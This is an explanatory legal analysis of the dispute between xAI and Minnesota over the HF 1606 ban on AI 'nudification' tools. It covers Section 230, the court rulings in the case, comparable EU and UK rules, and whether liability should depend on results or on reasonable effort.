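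### Does Section 230 protect Grok?

Under Section 230, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied, so someone libelled in a post on X can normally sue its author but not X. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

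The plaintiffs argue that this definition describes xAI because Grok generated the pictures, so X was not merely displaying someone else's content. xAI can reply that the user supplied the photograph and the instruction, and that Grok only carried out the instruction.

Courts usually decide such disputes by asking whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In a 2008 case about a website for finding flatmates, the Ninth Circuit denied immunity for requiring users to state their sex and whether they had children, because the questions helped produce the alleged discrimination. It allowed immunity for a blank box where users could write whatever they liked. The comparison favours the plaintiffs even though Grok's request box is also blank, because the model drew the exposed body that makes the picture unlawful.

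Plaintiffs can also get around the statute by suing over the design of the product instead of the publication of a picture, as the people who sued Snap over its speed filter did. That works best for harm that occurs when Grok makes the image. A claim for the humiliation of having thousands of people see the image on X comes closer to treating the company as a publisher.

Minnesota's lawyers have made an argument that xAI could use in these suits. To show that the state's ban does not restrict xAI's own speech, they say that Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, merely helps users create content. They quote a Ninth Circuit decision granting a website Section 230 immunity, in which the court said that tools for other people's communication are not content themselves. xAI is also in an awkward position, because it describes the output as "images and videos that users create" while invoking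 freedom of speech to defend the tool. A court can avoid the problem by holding that xAI is partly responsible for creating a picture but does not use it to express any idea of its own.

### xAI sues a user

In July 2026 xAI sued a Grok user over sexualised deepfakes. MPR News reports in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) that the company has begun suing people it accuses of evading Grok's blocks to make sexual images of others without their consent.

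Such suits treat the user as responsible. They have some value, since a user who works around a filter can't claim to have misunderstood what the tool was for, and a well-publicised judgment might deter others. But they depend on account records, which victims don't have. A charity told Minnesota's legislators that more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

But lawsuits can reach only a small share of the people who misuse Grok. xAI says it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests followed. Even a company as rich as SpaceX will not sue 50,000 people. Any damages xAI won would not compensate the people in the pictures, who would have to bring their own claims.

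### What Minnesota's law forbids

The campaign for the law began before the Grok episode. In February 2026 three women told a legislative committee that one man they had known and trusted for years had used software to make pornographic images of them. One said he had targeted more than 80 other women and had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account. Another missed two months of work and went into debt while helping to identify and notify the other women.

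House File 1606 (HF 1606) applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or software, and forbids them to let users nudify images. Software nudifies an image or video if it meets both parts of a test:

- it alters or generates the picture to show an intimate part that the original, unaltered picture of an identifiable person did not show;
- the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

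The law exempts tools that require a human creator to apply substantial technical or artistic skill. This protects ordinary use of Photoshop but not a service that needs only a typed request. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* reports that the station's reporters put a picture from Facebook into a free app in April and had a convincing fake photograph and video in less than a minute.

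The ban takes its definition of an intimate part from the state's criminal law on sexual assault. The definition includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so the state accepts that the ban can apply to pictures without nudity. The state says a provider may not let users change a photograph of a fully clothed man so that he appears in small swimming trunks, although a photograph of a competitive swimmer in the same trunks is lawful. On that reading, the law covers the bikini pictures on X.

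HF 1606 took effect on 1 August 2026. Constantin (2026) explains in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the law carries a penalty of up to $500,000, and that liability depends only on whether a user created a covered image, regardless of what the provider knew or intended.

### xAI's objections and the state's answers

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July. It does not deny that the state has a compelling interest in preventing nude images of people who have not consented. Its case is that HF 1606 is overbroad, meaning that it forbids so much lawful speech that a court should strike down the whole law. "The examples are endless," the complaint declares in the part that MPR News quotes, and it lists humorous, scientific, artistic and satirical pictures.

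Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones. The state argues that xAI can't do this because it gives large figures for illegal pictures and none for lawful ones. That is a good argument against striking down the whole law, but it matters less to someone whose picture is lawful. A later court could still protect that person without rejecting the rest of the statute.

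The two sides also disagree about how strictly a court should review the law. If HF 1606 restricts speech because of its content, the state has to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. If it regulates conduct, the state has to show only that the law serves a substantial interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The state compares Grok's editing feature to a lock pick and says the law forbids a function, not an idea. xAI answers that the law applies only to pictures that show certain things. Both descriptions are accurate, since the law regulates a tool according to what the pictures it makes contain. Courts have had few chances to decide how the First Amendment treats such a rule.

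The state's defense of the ban is weakest on satire. xAI gives the example of a male politician whom Grok turns into a shirtless strongman. The state replies that the ban exempts parody because it covers only images realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. But a viewer may understand that the politician never posed as a strongman and still believe that the chest is his, so the ban could still cover the image. The state also says that a satirist could use Photoshop instead, but he would need that alternative only if the ban covered the AI version.

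Consent raises a similar difficulty. The law has no exception for people who agree to the edit, and the state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That answers most cases, but an actor might agree to an artificial nude scene so that she does not have to undress in front of a film crew. Still, such people are probably few compared with those whom strangers nudify.

xAI would prefer the narrower definitions in Minnesota's existing deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The state responds that these laws act too late. Somebody has to find the picture before a platform can remove it, and prosecutors have to identify an offender whom they can bring to court. It adds that the violation occurs when the software makes the picture, since the user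 has already seen it. Its argument is convincing for the colleague, who may never learn that the image exists.

The state also quotes *MGM v. Grokster*, in which the Supreme Court recognised that suing a product's distributor may be the only practical way to enforce rights when many users infringe them. HF 1606 does not depend on this kind of secondary liability, which *Cox v. Sony* has since narrowed in copyright law.

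xAI's most important objection for built-in controls is that HF 1606 has no safe harbour for providers that try in good faith to prevent nudification, as *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* reports (Levy and Ortutay, 2026). xAI says that it forbids such images and enforces that rule, but could still owe $500,000 if a single user manages to make one.

The state answers that xAI, which reports suspending 50,000 accounts, evidently knows how to find misuse and cannot "play the proverbial ostrich". This argument shows that xAI knew about the problem and could have done more, but it does not justify setting the same maximum penalty per image for a provider with an excellent filter as for a provider with none.

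The state also argues that xAI cannot speak for its users, because it already forbids them to make the images that the law covers. This argument holds for a user who wants to undress a colleague in an image. But xAI's rules concern nude and sexual pictures, while the state reads the law as also covering a picture of a politician without his shirt, and xAI and its users want the same thing for pictures like that.

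### Monitoring is not xAI's complaint

The state's brief answers xAI's objections one by one, covering satire, consent, pictures without nudity and liability without fault. None of them concerns surveillance, although a provider might be expected to object that a ban like this would force it to watch its users. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a record of the case, lists only two legal theories, overbreadth and content-based restriction of speech, both under the First Amendment.

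Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added location-based controls. To comply this way, xAI has to know roughly where users are, but not who they are. Websites usually estimate a user's location from an IP address.

xAI also reported that its moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%. That figure could support either side. If the extra requests were attempts to undress people, the safeguards that xAI uses elsewhere let many of them through. If they were requests for beach pictures and shirtless politicians, the law has cost innocent users something. xAI could settle the matter by having an independent reviewer examine a sample of them.

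Liability for every image does put some pressure on providers to monitor users. A user who keeps rewording a refused request may eventually succeed, and under HF 1606 the provider is liable for the resulting image, so it has reason to count refusals and close accounts, as xAI already does. The pressure is modest, because a count of refusals reveals far less than stored conversations, and checking the finished image catches many reworded requests anyway.

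### Where the case stands

District Judge Donovan Frank refused to issue a restraining order on 31 July, the day before the law took effect. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, and the judge thought the delay suggested the company faced no immediate harm.

On 18 August the US Justice Department filed a statement in the case. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that HF 1606 goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The next day Frank heard arguments on a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement until the lawsuit ended.

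Frank refused that request on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes him as writing that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". xAI had not shown that it was likely to lose money or users soon, and it had already changed Grok for Minnesotans. Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) quotes his remark that the constitutional issues "are complex".

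xAI appealed the same day. Frank also declined to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported on 9 September. Then, on 2 October, the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals granted xAI an injunction and put the law on hold while it considers the case. The state's request to dismiss the lawsuit is also waiting, because the district court agreed on 1 September to postpone it.

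Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts usually consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an injunction, so the order is a good sign for xAI. But the judges may have thought that the law was too broad, that the penalties were too dangerous to risk during an appeal, or that Frank was too severe about the delay. No court has ruled on whether a state may hold providers liable for nudified images.

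### The European Union and Britain

European legislators chose a different scope for their ban. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to add nudification to the practices that the AI Act forbids. The agreed ban covers systems offered for making sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems offered without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. The second category extends the ban to general-purpose models such as Grok. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. Forbidden practices carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

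A provider in Europe can therefore defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable, even if one user got past them. The European rule also depends on consent, unlike Minnesota's. The difference may be small in practice, because the easiest safeguard is to refuse every request to undress a real person.

British law has focused more on the person who wants the picture. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult, or to ask for one, without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Someone who asks Grok for such an image can be guilty even if Grok refuses. In January ministers also promised to outlaw the supply of tools designed for nudification. That ban would apply to DeepNude, but the maker of a general image editor could argue that it designed its product for something else.

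Britain regulates general services mainly through the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to take proportionate measures against illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, began investigating X over the Grok images in January 2026.

| Rule | Who is responsible | What breaks the rule | Do good safeguards excuse a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Whoever owns or controls the website, app or software | A user makes a covered image | No, though a court might reduce the penalty |
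| EU ban agreed in May 2026 | Companies that offer or use the system | Offering it for nudification, or without reasonable safety measures | Yes, for a general-purpose system |
| Britain's image offence | The person who makes or requests the image | Acting without consent or a reasonable belief in it | The offence is aimed at users |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Social networks and similar services | Failing to take proportionate measures | Yes |

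### Results or reasonable effort

A rule about results suits nudification because a court can compare the original picture with the altered one to see whether the provider's software produced what the law forbids. The court does not have to study how xAI trained a filter or rely on the company's account of how hard it tried. The same rule would be unworkable for the bank email, where the harm depends on the sender's purpose.

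The case for judging effort is that no filter is perfect, but a penalty for each image gives providers a reason to keep improving their filters. Suppose, with invented figures, that users in Minnesota try to nudify someone 100,000 times a year and a provider's filter stops 99.9% of those attempts. The remaining 100 images expose the provider to penalties of up to $50 million. A filter that stops 99.99% would let through 10 images and reduce the maximum to $5 million, so building it could save the provider up to $45 million in penalties. If a court judged only effort and accepted the first filter as reasonable, the provider would owe nothing in either case and might never improve it.

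But the provider can also switch the feature off in Minnesota. If picture editing earns it $3 million a year there, that is safer than risking $5 million, even with the better filter. People who wanted to restore old family photographs would then lose the service too, not just those who wanted to make fake nudes of their colleagues. Ramakrishnan sees this danger in strict liability, and xAI's partial withdrawal of features from Minnesota shows that it can happen.

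Much of that danger comes from the size of the penalty. At $10,000 an image, the provider would owe at most $1 million with the first filter and $100,000 with the better one. It could afford to stay, and improving the filter would still save it $900,000. Minnesota's law sets only a maximum, so a court could impose a smaller penalty on a careful provider, but a company deciding whether to offer a feature has to consider the worst case.

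One weakness of a rule about effort is that someone has to define reasonable safeguards. In January 2026 xAI could have pointed to its policy, its new filter and its suspended accounts as evidence of a serious effort, while Reuters was still getting sexualised images for most of its requests. A regulator could avoid this by testing the product directly instead of relying on the company's description of its safeguards. It could, for example, require the filter to block a set share of several thousand attempts that the provider has not seen, and repeat the test after each major update.

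Neither kind of rule removes the alternatives to Grok. FOX 9 found that some apps were still making explicit images while xAI's lawsuit was under way. HF 1606 applies to those apps as well as to Grok, though collecting $500,000 from an anonymous website abroad would be difficult. The law could still protect many people from casual users, since Grok's tool had appeared directly beneath people's photographs.

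A legislature can also treat compensation and punishment separately. A woman suffers the same harm whether her picture got past a good filter or the provider had no filter at all. The law could let her recover her losses in both cases and reserve the $500,000 penalty for providers that failed an independent test or never took one. A careful provider would then pay in proportion to the harm its product still causes, while a careless one would pay much more.
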